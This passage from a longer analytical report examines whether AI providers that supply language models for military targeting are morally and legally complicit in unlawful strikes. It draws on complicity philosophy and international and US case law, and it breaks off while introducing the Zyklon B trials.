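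**Responsibility (R)** depends on whether the contributor acted voluntarily, knew they were contributing, and knew that the other party's act was wrong. If any of these is missing, R is zero and so is the blame. People count as knowing what they could and should have found out. Lepora and Goodin judge people by what they could have known when they acted, and a provider acts when it signs the contract. Even if it can't read its customer's prompts, at that point it can still ask for reports on how the customer uses the model and read what journalists and the UN have published about earlier strikes.

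**Contribution (C)** has several parts, and the most important here is centrality. Lepora and Goodin measure it by considering all the ways the wrong could come about, weighting each by its probability, and taking the share in which the contribution is necessary. A contribution also counts for more if it comes late in the chain of events, has irreversible effects, or comes from someone who helped plan the wrong. A provider is usually some distance from the strike and has no part in planning it, but a company that can't shut down a deployed model can't easily reverse its contribution.

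**Shared purpose (S)** is how far the contributor shares the wrongdoer's goals, how strongly the contributor wants to achieve them, and how much that desire guides the contributor's actions.

Someone whose own acts make up part of the wrong is a co-principal and falls outside this scale. The online summary treats a researcher who improves facial recognition as a contributor to the harm that follows, but it counts as co-principals the consultants who customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people. Most providers are closer to the researcher, but one that adapted a model to a plan it knew was unlawful would be closer to the consultants.

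Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider's model summarises intercepted messages for a unit that carries out 100 strikes a year, five of them unlawful. The five unlawful strikes have a total badness of 100. The other 95 add nothing, unless the war is unjust and McMahan is right that killing for an unjust cause is wrong. The provider signed the contract freely (1), is fairly sure that the unit uses the summaries to choose targets (0.8), and has read credible but unconfirmed reports of unlawful strikes (0.5). Multiplying these numbers, which is one simple way to combine them, gives R = 0.4. Weighted by probability, the summaries are essential in a fifth of the ways an unlawful strike could happen. If the other parts of the contribution factor roughly cancel out, C = 0.2. The provider does not want unlawful strikes, so S = 0. Its blame is 0.4 × 100 × 0.2 = 8.

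The 8 can serve as a baseline for changing one factor at a time, but it means nothing by itself. Shared purpose ranges from 0 to 20 in this example.

| What changes | R | B | C | S | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 | 100 | 0.2 | 0 | 8 |
| The company could not have known that any strikes were unlawful | 0 | 100 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| The company confirms the reports and carries on | 0.8 | 100 | 0.2 | 0 | 16 |
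| The unit carries out ten unlawful strikes | 0.4 | 200 | 0.2 | 0 | 16 |
| A rival's model is ready to take over | 0.4 | 100 | 0.05 | 0 | 2 |
| The unit can rarely find targets without the summaries | 0.4 | 100 | 0.8 | 0 | 32 |
| The company wants the unlawful strikes to succeed | 0.4 | 100 | 0.2 | 20 | 16 |

Varying contribution changes the result most, from 2 to 32, because its plausible range is so wide. The formula gives it no extra weight, since doubling R, B or C doubles the blame when S is zero. But R multiplies both halves of the formula, so only R can bring the blame to zero regardless of how much the company helped or what it wanted. Anyone investigating a real provider should probably first find out what the company knew, and then how heavily the unit relied on the model.

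Oddly, the formula doesn't multiply shared purpose by badness, so wanting a petty theft to succeed adds as much blame as wanting a massacre to succeed, unless the scale for S already allows for the difference. There is also no agreed way to measure the inputs. *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, a review of the book, finds the framework "a bit clunky" but helpful for thinking through a predicament, which seems about right. Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024), in *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, use it without numbers. They ask what fertility doctors know about the unproven treatments their clinics promote, and how much the clinics depend on the doctors. They conclude that the doctors are complicit, largely because clinics can't offer most of these treatments without them.

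### If another company would do it anyway

A provider might object that its choice changes nothing. The argument has three premises:

1. If this provider refuses, another will supply an equivalent model.
2. Supplying the model therefore makes no difference to how many people the military kills unlawfully.
3. Contributing to a wrong is not itself wrong if it makes no difference.

It follows that supplying the model is not wrong.

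Recent history supports the first premise, at least over a year or so. Palantir stepped in when Google left Project Maven, and OpenAI's and xAI's models have now replaced Claude there. But replacement takes time. Claude was probably still the only leading language model in Maven on the day of the Minab strike, and the Pentagon was still moving classified work off it in September 2026. The premise is also true partly because companies act on it. OpenAI and xAI could each defend selling by correctly saying that the other is willing to sell, but neither could use that argument if they all refused.

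The second premise holds only if the substitute is equivalent in every way that affects who dies, including its accuracy, what it refuses to do and when it becomes available. A small chance of making a difference can also matter when lives are at stake. Suppose refusing has a one in ten chance of delaying a unit's use of such tools by a year, and the delay would prevent five unlawful strikes. On average, refusing would prevent half an unlawful strike, though it would most likely prevent none.

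A company may contribute to an outcome even if it makes no difference to it. If four members of a firing squad hit the heart at the same moment, no single shot was necessary for the death, but it would be absurd to conclude that none of the shots contributed to it. Lepora and Goodin call each shot potentially essential, because it would have been necessary if the other guns had jammed. Katz similarly argues that a consumer's purchase can contribute causally to a company's wrongdoing without making a difference to it.

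The third premise is the weakest. Gardner considers an arms dealer who says that somebody else would have made the sale. The dealer may have prevented similar deals by competitors, but that doesn't cancel out his own deals, because he is responsible for them in a way that he isn't responsible for his competitors'. He can use their deals to justify his own only if he made his in order to prevent theirs, and most arms dealers plainly didn't.

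A strict consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, could reply that the dealer's reasons are irrelevant to the victims, and that the sale made nothing worse if the same people die either way. Gardner answers that this erases the distinction between what a person does and what others do, and he doubts that a morality addressed to individual agents can make sense without that distinction. A simpler problem is that a hitman could use the same argument whenever a second hitman was available, and hardly anyone would accept it.

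Replaceability is a questionable reason to reduce blame. In the table above, the company's blame falls from 8 to 2 when a rival is ready to replace it, because the company's summaries become less central. But a hitman isn't less to blame because there is another one in town, and a rival's readiness to sell changes nothing about what the first company did or knew. The reduction makes more sense as advice before the event, because a company has less reason to refuse if its refusal would save nobody. Lepora and Goodin say they intend their framework as advice of this kind.

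### Staying in order to reduce harm

A careful provider can argue more convincingly that it should stay, because if it leaves, a less careful company will take its place and more civilians will die. This argument meets Gardner's condition if the company actually stays to prevent those deaths. Lepora and Goodin's view also supports it. They hold that contributing to a wrong can be right if it is the only way to achieve some greater good. Their book opens with a soldier in a war-torn country asking Lepora whether he should use condoms when committing rape. She said yes, to spare the women infection and pregnancy, and wondered whether her answer made her complicit. The model case in the review of the book is Oskar Schindler, who consorted with Nazis and contributed to their war effort while protecting more than a thousand Jews.

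Schindler could count the people he saved, but a provider would have to show that its model leads to fewer unlawful deaths than its replacement would, and it is poorly placed to do so. Once Anthropic had handed over Claude Gov, it could not read the prompts or block a request, so any protection had to come from the model's training or the contract. Training might help, since a model that warned analysts when a target file was years out of date could have saved lives at Minab. Claude was in Maven at the time, but it is not publicly known whether it processed the file on the school. Providers also don't test their models for military decision support, so they lack the evidence they would need to defend themselves.

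A more accurate model might also lead to more civilian deaths if it lets the military strike more often. Suppose it halves the share of unlawful strikes from 2 per cent to 1, but weekly strikes rise from 100 to 300. Unlawful strikes then go up from two a week to three. The provider can reply that its model should be compared with the rival's model that would replace it. If that model would also allow 300 strikes a week, but with 2 per cent of them unlawful, there would be six unlawful strikes a week, and the provider prevents three of them by staying. This reply works only if the rival's model would allow about as many strikes and a larger share would be unlawful. A company that advertises its model as far more capable than anyone else's will have trouble arguing that a rival's would allow as many strikes.

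Military contracts pay well, so harm reduction is unlikely to be any provider's only reason for staying. Mixed motives don't have to defeat the argument for staying, since even good people often act for several reasons. A reasonable test is whether the company is trying to find out if its presence saves anyone, and whether it would leave if it learned that it didn't. A company that would never leave also has little leverage over its customer.

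Some people will reject the argument even if the provider saves more civilians than it helps to kill, because the civilians who die are not the ones it saves. They think people have a stronger reason to avoid doing wrong themselves than to prevent wrongs by others. Gardner is sympathetic to the opposite view. He imagines kidnappers who will torture a hundred people to death unless their captive tortures one, and takes seriously the idea that the captive should do it. Lepora and Goodin also allow such trade-offs, but insist that a wrong remains a wrong even when it is outweighed.

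In principle, a careful provider could be complicit and still be right to stay. It would need some evidence that its presence reduces unlawful deaths, not just an expectation that a worse company would replace it.

### Where morality goes further than law

Kutz explains that in British and American criminal law, an accomplice is liable for the principal's own crime. The law therefore has good reason to be strict about who counts as an accomplice. Moral blame comes in degrees and carries no prison sentence, so it can apply to weaker and more distant contributions.

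Moral complicity covers wrongs that aren't crimes, such as a careless failure to check a target. It also covers companies that should have known what their customer was doing and deliberately didn't ask, whether or not their ignorance would protect them in court. *Silence as complicity and action as silence* (Donohue, 2024) argues that silence sometimes amounts to moral complicity. This could apply to a provider that learns of unlawful strikes during a military briefing and tells no one.

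Moral complicity can also extend to people a prosecutor would probably never consider, such as an engineer who improved the model for military use or an investor who backed the contract knowing its purpose. Their obligations depend on what they did. Stanbury and colleagues say that a complicit person must respond meaningfully, which might mean challenging the practice, reducing their own role, or openly declaring and justifying it. A provider's response should include trying to find out what its model did. Amodei may have been telling the truth when he said he did not know whether Claude had played a part in the Minab strike, but Anthropic would still have a moral duty to ask the Pentagon and to publish whatever it could of the answer.

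## How much help counts

To prove complicity in a criminal court, a prosecutor has to show that the accused's help actually affected the crime (the conduct side of the offence, or *actus reus*) and that the accused had the required state of mind. Some philosophers call a person complicit even for help that merely might have mattered. The conduct side is difficult to apply to a general-purpose model because judges have never given a figure for how large the effect must be, and because for several years they disagreed about whether help with an army's whole war effort counts as help with its soldiers' crimes.

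### The Furundžija test

Aiding and abetting is usually defined as practical assistance, encouragement or moral support that has a substantial effect on the crime. The definition comes from *Prosecutor v. Anto Furundzija* (1998), decided by the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). Furundžija, a Bosnian Croat commander, went on interrogating a prisoner while another soldier raped her. The judges convicted him as a co-perpetrator of torture and as an aider and abettor of outrages upon personal dignity, including rape, according to IWPR, a news organisation that followed the trials.

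Before Furundžija, a 1996 UN draft code and the tribunal's first trial had both required "direct and substantial" help, according to Case Matrix Network, a legal reference service. The judges in that case dropped "direct" and held that help need not be tangible.

*Aiding and abetting*, a digest of case law from the IRMCT, the body that took over the tribunal's work, includes the 2004 appeal of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat general. The judges held that a prosecutor need not prove that the help caused the crime, or that the crime would have failed without it. Help can count whether it comes before, during or after the crime, and it can come from far away, so distance alone doesn't protect a supplier in California.

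Whether an effect is substantial depends on the facts of each case. Judges have come closest to a measure in cases where the accused failed to act, asking whether the crime would have been substantially less likely if the accused had done their duty. A similar comparison seems sensible for active help, though the tribunals haven't adopted it as a general test. If a commander had a 90 per cent chance of carrying out a massacre with a supplier's trucks and an 85 per cent chance without them, the trucks made little difference. If the chance without them was 30 per cent, they made a large difference, even though the massacre might have happened anyway.

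Some support contributes too little to a crime to count as complicity. Vladimir Lazarević commanded the Yugoslav army corps in Kosovo in 1999, when Serbian and Yugoslav forces drove at least 700,000 Kosovo Albanians from the province. ICTY's *Appeal Judgement Summary for Šainović et al* (2014) explains why the judges discounted part of the case against him. His failure to have crimes investigated might have hindered prosecutors, but nobody had shown that it substantially contributed to further expulsions. His inspections of his troops didn't count either, because encouragement can only contribute to a crime if the perpetrators are aware of it. By that standard, a chief executive's speech in support of a war wouldn't count unless the soldiers who went on to commit crimes knew about it.

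Failing to act counts as help only if the accused had a legal duty to act and the means to do so. Anthropic could not shut down a deployed model, so it could hardly be guilty of leaving one running. This defence wouldn't cover delivering the next version, which would be a positive act.

The provider must also have helped a human criminal, because a machine can't form the mental state that a crime requires. Coco (2026) argues in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* that if a fully autonomous system carried out an entire attack, there might be no crime for its developer to assist, unless someone committed one by launching it. Oddly, this means a provider that requires a person to approve every strike also ensures there is someone whose crime it could be accused of assisting.

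### The dispute over specific direction

A company that supplies an army can usually say that it was helping with the war and not with the crimes. Whether this is a defence came to depend on a phrase in a 1999 appeal judgment, which described an accomplice's acts as "specifically directed" to assist a particular crime. For years judges repeated the phrase without relying on it. The Blaškić judges approved a definition that contained it and, in the next paragraph, the Furundžija definition, which omits it. Judges could leave the matter open because most of the accomplices in earlier cases had been close to the crimes, such as a prison warden, men who guarded prisoners and officials who handed out weapons before a massacre. The accused in the next four cases were much further from the crimes.

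| Accused | Whom he helped | What he supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momčilo Perišić, head of the Yugoslav army | The Bosnian Serb army | Officers on Yugoslav pay, rifles, cannons, mortar shells, training and communications, often free of charge | 27 years at trial in 2011; acquittal on appeal in February 2013 |
| Charles Taylor, president of Liberia | Rebels in Sierra Leone | Arms, ammunition, fighters, radio links, money and refuge | 50 years, upheld in September 2013 |
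| Vladimir Lazarević, Yugoslav corps commander (tried with the politician Nikola Šainović) | Yugoslav troops in Kosovo | Soldiers, equipment and weapons, including tanks, for operations he helped to plan | Conviction upheld in January 2014 |
| Jovica Stanišić and Franko Simatović, senior officers in Serbia's state security service | A special unit and other Serb forces in Croatia and Bosnia | Training, money, equipment and deployment | Acquittal at trial in May 2013; retrial ordered in December 2015 |

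The trial judges found that Perišić knew about crimes in Sarajevo and Srebrenica and that his aid had contributed substantially to them. In ICTY's *Perisic Appeal Judgement* (2013), a majority still acquitted him, holding that when an accomplice is remote from the crime, the prosecutor must separately prove that the aid was specifically directed at it. "General assistance which could be used for both lawful and unlawful activities" is usually not enough.

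The majority then found that the aid was not directed at the crimes. The Bosnian Serb army was fighting a war as well as committing crimes, so helping it was not automatically criminal. Records of Yugoslavia's Supreme Defence Council showed the country's leaders discussing supply levels and salaries. Perišić had turned down requests that arrived outside official channels. Some of his supplies went to units that committed crimes, but the majority thought this was consistent with a policy of helping the war effort as a whole. Judge Liu Daqun dissented, and regarded aid on this scale as a prime example of what the law of aiding and abetting is meant to cover. One of the trial judges, Bakone Moloto, had already taken the majority's side in 2011, when he warned that a conviction would "criminalise the act of war", according to *Yugoslav Army Chief Acquitted on Appeal*.

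Seven months later, the Special Court for Sierra Leone refused to follow the Perišić judgment when it upheld Taylor's conviction for aiding and abetting and for planning crimes. Its appeal judges found that customary international law did not require specific direction. They also held that Taylor need not have helped the particular fighters who committed each crime, because the test was the effect of his help on the crimes. Their decision was easier because the court had found that the rebels terrorised civilians as a deliberate strategy, which made help with their war hard to separate from help with their crimes.

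Lazarević had relied on Perišić's acquittal, but in January 2014 the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges, with one dissent, rejected the approach behind it. According to the ICTY (2015), they had examined the tribunal's own decisions, trials from after the Second World War, national laws and international instruments, and found no general rule requiring specific direction. Osservatorio Balcani e Caucaso's *The Stanišić and Simatović case* suggests that a change of judges explains the reversal better than the Taylor ruling does. The prosecutor promptly asked the tribunal to reconsider Perišić's acquittal, the American Society of International Law (ASIL) reported, but the judges refused.

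Trial judges acquitted Stanišić and Simatović three months after Perišić's acquittal, finding that their help was not specifically directed at the crimes. ICTY's *Appeal Judgement Summary for Stanišić and Simatović* (2015) records that a majority found it a legal error to require specific direction and told the new trial judges to apply the Furundžija definition. In 2021 those judges convicted both men of aiding and abetting crimes in the Bosnian town of Bosanski Šamac, largely because they had organised the training and deployment of the forces involved. In 2023 the appeal judges also held them responsible as members of a joint criminal plan and raised their sentences from 12 years to 15.

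Perišić's acquittal is now an outlier, and a national court applying customary law would probably not follow it. The reversal seems right, because under the Perišić test a man who brings one crate of rifles to killers is guilty, while a general who equips their whole army may not be, even if both know exactly what will happen. Moloto's worry is still reasonable, because large armies in long wars nearly always commit some crimes and their suppliers usually know it. The Furundžija test addresses it by requiring that the help substantially affect particular crimes and that the helper know of them. Applying that test, the judges upheld Lazarević's conviction for the expulsions but also his acquittal for murder, since nobody had proved he knew that the troops were going in to kill.

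A general-purpose model is, almost by definition, the kind of aid that Perišić supplied. The same version of Claude can help an analyst find a radar station or a school, and the customer chooses which to look for. If the law required specific direction, a provider would nearly always win. Its usage policy would be good evidence in its defence, much as Perišić's refusals were in his. Only a provider that fitted a model to an unlawful plan, or supplied a group that did nothing but commit crimes, would face much risk of liability. Without the requirement, the case would depend on how much the model affected the crime and what the company knew.

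### Chemicals, weapons and open services

Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, sold Saddam Hussein's government more than 1,000 tonnes of thiodiglycol in the 1980s. The textile industry uses it in dyeing, but it is also a precursor of mustard gas, which Iraq used against Iranian soldiers and Kurdish civilians. Dutch courts convicted him of complicity in war crimes, and his final sentence was sixteen and a half years. The courts applied Dutch rules on complicity, so the case is only a loose guide to what an international tribunal would consider substantial assistance.

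His contribution was unusually easy to establish because the chemical physically became part of the weapon. The courts compared his deliveries with Iraq's production of mustard gas and concluded that some of his thiodiglycol had gone into gas used in 1987 and 1988. A tonne of the chemical can go into only one batch of gas, whereas one copy of a language model can assist any number of lawful and unlawful strikes, and nothing of it remains at the site.

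Weapons have fewer peaceful uses than dyeing chemicals, but supplying them to an army is usually lawful. Courts therefore pay more attention to how closely the supply was connected to the crime. IRMCT gives the example of Augustin Ngirabatware, a Rwandan minister who handed weapons to militiamen while urging them to kill Tutsis. The judges thought his absence from the killings was irrelevant. In an earlier Bosnian case, a witness saw the accused unloading weapons six months before an attack, and the judges thought the delay made a connection less likely.

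The US Supreme Court has been much more protective of companies whose services are open to almost anyone. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They alleged that the group recruited and raised money on the platforms, that the companies knew this, and that their algorithms recommended its posts to people likely to be interested. The Court unanimously rejected the claim because the algorithms matched all kinds of content with users in the same way, and the companies hadn't given the group special treatment or helped with the attack itself. They had failed to remove the group's accounts, but no law required them to.

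*Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) concerned a more dangerous product. The Mexican government sued American gunmakers for supplying dealers who sold guns illegally to traffickers working for drug cartels. The Court accepted that some such sales happen and that the manufacturers know it. But Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the companies assisted. A plaintiff who instead accuses a company of assisting a whole category of crimes has to show help that is "pervasive, systemic, and culpable". Neither the manufacturers' normal sales through distributors nor their failure to police the dealers met this standard. On the Court's reasoning, ordinary merchants don't become accomplices by knowing that some fraction of buyers will misuse their goods.

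Both cases were civil claims under US statutes that failed on the written complaint, before trial. The rulings show how a US court would probably approach a software company, but they don't define war crimes.

In *Taamneh*, the Court left room for liability when sales are out of the ordinary, citing *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943). In that case, a drug company sold a small-town doctor thousands of morphine tablets a month by post, when a normal practice would have needed a few hundred a year. The quantities, and the company's efforts to encourage them, helped make an otherwise lawful seller a participant in the doctor's illegal trade. An AI provider might likewise become a participant in unlawful strikes if it kept increasing a military unit's capacity after learning that the unit used the model mainly for such strikes.

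### Trading help against state of mind

In *Taamneh*, the Court considered help and state of mind together, so a plaintiff with less evidence of one needs more of the other. The approach comes from *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983). Linda Hamilton's partner, Bernard Welch, killed a man during a burglary. Hamilton had never gone on a burglary, but for years she had kept the accounts and typed the letters for Welch's business in stolen goods. An appeals court held her liable for the killing. The work was ordinary secretarial work, but she did so much of it for so long that the judges could infer she knew what she was assisting.

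This sliding scale works a little like Lepora and Goodin's formula, which multiplies responsibility by contribution. If a militia subscribes to an ordinary chatbot and uses it to translate a few messages, a court would need strong evidence that the company meant to help with an attack. If the company's engineers spend a year fitting the chatbot to the militia's targeting process, the court could infer a guilty state of mind from the work itself. International tribunals, by contrast, require both knowledge and a substantial effect in every case, so even perfect knowledge can't make up for help that had little effect.

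Anthropic would be in a weaker position than Twitter on the American scale. Twitter treated Islamic State like any other user, whereas Anthropic built Claude Gov for national security customers and allowed them uses that it denied to the public. The gunmakers' defence would help Anthropic more, because most of what an army does with a model is lawful and some of it has nothing to do with killing.

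### One strike, prepared twice

An example can separate the things a model might contribute. Suppose a commander decides to kill the families of enemy officers in their homes, which is plainly a war crime. The staff have to find the addresses. In one version, ten analysts spend two twelve-hour days reading intercepted messages and property records, and find one house. In the other, two analysts give the same material to a language model, which identifies the same house within an hour. In both versions, a missile then kills the family who live there.

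In an invented example, AI cuts the work from 240 analyst-hours to 2. *Code of War*, a 2026 legal blog post by Bechrakis, describes a similar change in Iran, with AI cutting the time from intelligence to strike from days to hours, but gives no measurements.

If the model only speeds up the search for a target, a family that would have been killed on Wednesday is killed on Monday. Criminal law treats hastening a death as causing it, but a two-day difference is weak grounds for saying that the model had a substantial effect. Speed matters more if the family moves every night, because the slower search would have led to an empty house. It also matters more if a legal review during those two days would have stopped the attack.

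Reducing the number of people needed for a strike may matter more than saving time. Each analyst who sees an unlawful order could refuse it or report it. Suppose each has a 10 per cent chance of objecting, independently of the others, and a single objection is enough to stop the strike. With ten analysts, the chance that nobody objects is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. With two, it is 81 per cent. A model that cuts the number of analysts from ten to two therefore makes the crime more than twice as likely, even if it doesn't improve the intelligence. Real analysts influence one another and commanders can replace them, so the true effect could be much smaller, but the model would still affect whether the crime happens, not only when.

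The model also lets the commander reach more families. If the ten analysts work in five pairs and each pair finds a house an hour, they find 120 houses in the 24 working hours that one house used to take. If the search order was random, the family in any one of those houses had only a 1 in 120 chance of being found in that time without the model. In practice the staff would start with the most wanted officers, so the family at the top of the list would probably have died either way. Those lower down died because of the extra capacity, if the commander had enough missiles.

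Target selection is the help most closely connected with the crime, because the model identifies the house to attack. International judges have convicted people for similar help. According to the IRMCT, Emmanuel Rukundo, a Rwandan military chaplain, identified victims to the people who then killed them. A provider doesn't point out victims itself, but when its general-purpose tool is used to select targets, it gives the killers much the same help, even though the same tool can also find radar stations or spelling mistakes.

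The provider could object that the ten analysts would have found the house anyway. This weakens the case against it if a court compares how likely the crime was with and without the model. It isn't a complete defence, because the Furundžija test doesn't require that the crime would have failed without the help. The provider has a stronger argument if an informer had already named the house and the model only tidied up the file.

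For a charge over a single strike, the provider's help with selecting the target is the most promising contribution to prove. Its contribution to the scale of operations is more useful to prove when the charge covers a whole campaign, because scale affects how many crimes the commander can commit.

### Tracing the model's part

A court would need records from inside the military system to connect a model with a particular strike. The target's file and its edit history could show which entries came from the model. Timestamped prompts and answers could show what the analysts asked and whether the model identified the target before or after someone else did. The court would also need to know whether the officer who approved the strike relied on the model's answer or on something derived from it.

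Experts could also repeat the work by giving the same documents to the same model, since Claude Gov doesn't change until a new version replaces it. Its answers can vary, so they might run the test 100 times. For comparison, they could give the documents to 100 analysts working without the model. If the model named the house in 90 runs and only 20 analysts did, the court would have good evidence that the model made the choice much more likely. The test would be fair only with the original settings and data, including any instructions that the integrator's software added to the original analysts' questions.

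Coco warns that AI systems make responsibility hard to trace because many people contribute to them and their workings are opaque. Opacity interferes less with proving the effect of help than with proving what someone foresaw. To prove the effect, a court needs to establish only that the model chose a house and that the officers acted on the choice, not why the model chose it. The number of contributors is a bigger problem. In Maven, a court would have to separate the language model's work from that of the computer-vision software, and for late 2026 it would also have to establish which company's model the analysts were using.

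Getting the records would probably be harder than interpreting them. Anthropic had no access to them, so it could not produce the evidence that might clear it. The Pentagon could refuse to release the records on grounds of secrecy, especially to a foreign prosecutor.

A prosecutor without logs could still rely on the overall amount of help. The ICTY noted that nobody had proved that the bullets and shells recovered from crime sites in Sarajevo and Srebrenica came from Perišić's army. The trial judges still found, partly because of the volume of his aid, that it had contributed substantially to the crimes. The appeal judges acquitted him on a separate ground, that the aid had not been proved to be specifically directed at the crimes.

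The equivalent evidence against a provider would be how much more the military could do with its model than without it. An official in Manson's book says language models made targeting five times faster. If that is right, and if analysts' time limited the number of strikes, then four out of five strikes depended on the extra capacity, but both assumptions are shaky.

Even a reliable average wouldn't show whether a particular unlawful strike was one of the four or the fifth. The naval base beside the school in Minab was a fixed and obvious target, which planners might well have attacked on the first day without a language model. Averages would be stronger evidence against a provider whose customer had committed hundreds of similar crimes, as Taylor's rebels did, because it is very unlikely that all of them would have happened without the extra capacity.

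## What the provider must know or intend

Besides showing that the help mattered, a prosecutor must prove the accomplice's state of mind. A company has no mind of its own, so a court usually starts by asking what the people who run it wanted, knew or suspected when they signed a contract or delivered a model. Suppliers rarely want their customers to commit crimes, but some know that they do. The tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda treated that knowledge as enough, while the International Criminal Court (ICC) accepts it under only one form of accomplice liability.

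### From purpose to carelessness

In the earlier example, a military unit uses a language model to find the homes of enemy officers so that soldiers can kill their families. An executive at the provider who renews the contract could have any of several states of mind.

| State of mind | The executive's position | Enough for an accomplice? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Wants the model to help with the killings | Yes |
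| Knowledge | Doesn't want the killings, but knows the unit uses the model for them | Yes at the Yugoslavia tribunal; by one route at the ICC |
| Wilful blindness | Thinks the unit probably does this, and cancels a briefing to avoid finding out | US courts generally treat it as knowledge; unsettled at the ICC |
| Recklessness | Sees a serious and unjustified risk of it, and renews anyway | Usually not |
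| Negligence | Has never thought about it, though a careful executive would have | No |

The American judge Learned Hand gave the classic statement of the purpose standard in *United States v. Peoni* (1938). Peoni sold counterfeit banknotes to a man named Regno, who sold them to a man named Dorsey, and the police caught Dorsey trying to pass them in Brooklyn. Peoni knew the notes were fake, but Hand overturned his conviction as Dorsey's accomplice because Peoni had no stake in what happened to them once Regno had paid. A provider that sells through an integrator might hope for the same protection. Anthropic had more of a stake in the end user than Peoni did, since it built Claude Gov for national security customers, but a provider can want the Pentagon to use its model without wanting the Pentagon to bomb a school.

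Wilful blindness requires more than not asking. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that a defendant must believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The defendant had copied a competitor's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer whether its own fryer infringed any patents, without mentioning the copying.

Contracts that stop a provider from reading its customer's prompts usually exist because armies don't show classified work to software companies. Such a contract could also be a deliberate step to avoid learning of crimes, but a prosecutor would need evidence that the provider already suspected crimes and preferred the arrangement for that reason.

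### Knowledge at the tribunals

At the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals, accomplices had to know that their acts assisted the crime. They also had to be aware of its essential elements, including the principal's state of mind, but they didn't have to share it. To be guilty, someone who arms the perpetrators of a genocide must know that they intend to destroy a group, but needn't care what happens to it. Coco thinks this standard would make AI cases easier to prosecute, because intent is so hard to prove in them.

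The Furundžija judges held that an accomplice doesn't need to know exactly which crime the principal will commit. It is enough to know that the principal will probably commit one of several crimes, if the principal then commits one of them. This requires less than certainty but more than awareness of a risk. Knowing about one crime doesn't make an accomplice liable for every other crime the principal commits, which is why appeals judges upheld Lazarević's acquittal for murder.

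If the attack on the school in Minab was a war crime, it was one of recklessness. Because complicity requires knowing the principal's state of mind, a provider would have had to know beforehand that officers were approving targets recklessly. Knowing that military files are sometimes out of date would not be nearly enough.

Coco describes a disagreement about how well the users of an AI system must understand it. Some would expect detailed technical knowledge, while others would ask only whether users knew what effects to expect in a particular operation. A provider, by contrast, knows its model better than anyone but may know very little about the operation in which a crime is committed.

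### The Rome Statute

Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute covers people who assist a crime "for the purpose of facilitating" it. Coco reads this as requiring that they intend to assist the crime, but not that they share the perpetrator's intent. Assisting the crime needn't be their ultimate aim. A programmer who takes a fee to find the families' addresses means to facilitate the killings, even if the programmer cares only about the money. A company that sells general access to a model earns the same whether or not its customer commits a crime, so it would normally fall outside this provision. Coco adds that the purpose requirement may apply only at the ICC, which would leave courts that apply customary law free to convict on knowledge alone.

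Prosecutors can also use Article 25(3)(d), which covers people who intentionally contribute to a crime by a group acting with a common purpose. The contributor must either aim to further the group's criminal activity or know that the group intends to commit the crime. Coco says this might cover, for example, a technology supplier that provides or maintains an AI system while aware that the client intends to use it for crimes.

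The leading case is that of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader. On 24 February 2003, fighters attacked Bogoro, a mostly Hema town in eastern Congo. According to the International Crimes Database, the town had an enemy military camp in the middle, so the attackers had a military target as well as a civilian one. Prosecutors charged Katanga as a principal, but in 2014 a majority of the judges convicted him only as an accessory, for helping to plan the operation and for being, in the words of the International Criminal Court, "the intermediary of choice" between the weapons suppliers and the killers. He knew that the militia planned to target the Hema population. One of the three judges dissented, and both sides dropped their appeals, so no appeal court has reviewed the majority's reasoning.

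According to International Justice Monitor (2013), the judges had said before the verdict that this form of liability required Katanga to have made a significant contribution, meant to do what he did, been aware that it contributed to the group's activities, and known that the group intended to commit the crime.

The last element is the hardest to prove against a provider. According to the judgment, as quoted in Case Matrix Network's *The contribution was made in the knowledge of the intention*, the accused must know of the group's intention to commit each specific crime, and "knowledge of a general criminal intention will not suffice". The judges accepted that fighters had committed rape and sexual slavery at Bogoro, but acquitted Katanga of those crimes because the evidence did not show that the crimes were part of the common purpose. The group must also have had the intention, meaning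 that its members meant to bring about the crime or knew that it would happen in the ordinary course of events.

Unlike Katanga's militia, an air force that recklessly hits a school has no plan to kill civilians, so there is no such intention for an accomplice to know about. Article 25(3)(d) is therefore a poor fit for Minab on the facts known so far. It would fit a case in which the customer had adopted an unlawful target list, such as a list of officers' families.

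A provider might gain the required knowledge from public threats. The Tech Justice Law Project cites several that President Trump made during the Iran war. On 7 March he wrote that he was considering "complete destruction and certain death" for areas and groups of people not previously considered as targets. On 5 April he promised to destroy every power plant and bridge in Iran, and on 7 April he warned that "a whole civilization will die tonight". The project argues that knowingly supplying AI in those circumstances would break the law.

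A commander-in-chief's threats are good evidence of what his forces may intend, and a provider can't claim to be unaware of them. But complicity requires an underlying crime, and a ceasefire took effect within days of the last threat. Under Katanga, a prosecutor would have to connect the threats to a particular attack that followed. If American forces had then destroyed Iran's civilian power supply on the president's orders, a provider that delivered a new model between the threats and the attack would have had great difficulty denying that it knew what those forces intended.

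### The sellers of Zyklon B

Few executives write down that they know about a customer's crimes, so courts have to infer their knowledge. In two trials after the Second World War, courts reached different conclusions about people who had profited from the same product.

Zyklon B was a pesticide made almost entirely of prussic acid. The German army and the SS used it to kill lice, and the SS also used it to murder people at Auschwitz and other camps. Bruno Tesch's firm, Tesch & Stabenow, was its exclusive agent east of the Elbe. The firm took orders and taught customers how to use the gas, which the manufacturer shipped to them directly. In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried Tesch, his deputy Karl Weinbacher and his senior technician Joachim Drosihn for supplying the gas "well knowing" that the SS would use it to kill prisoners.

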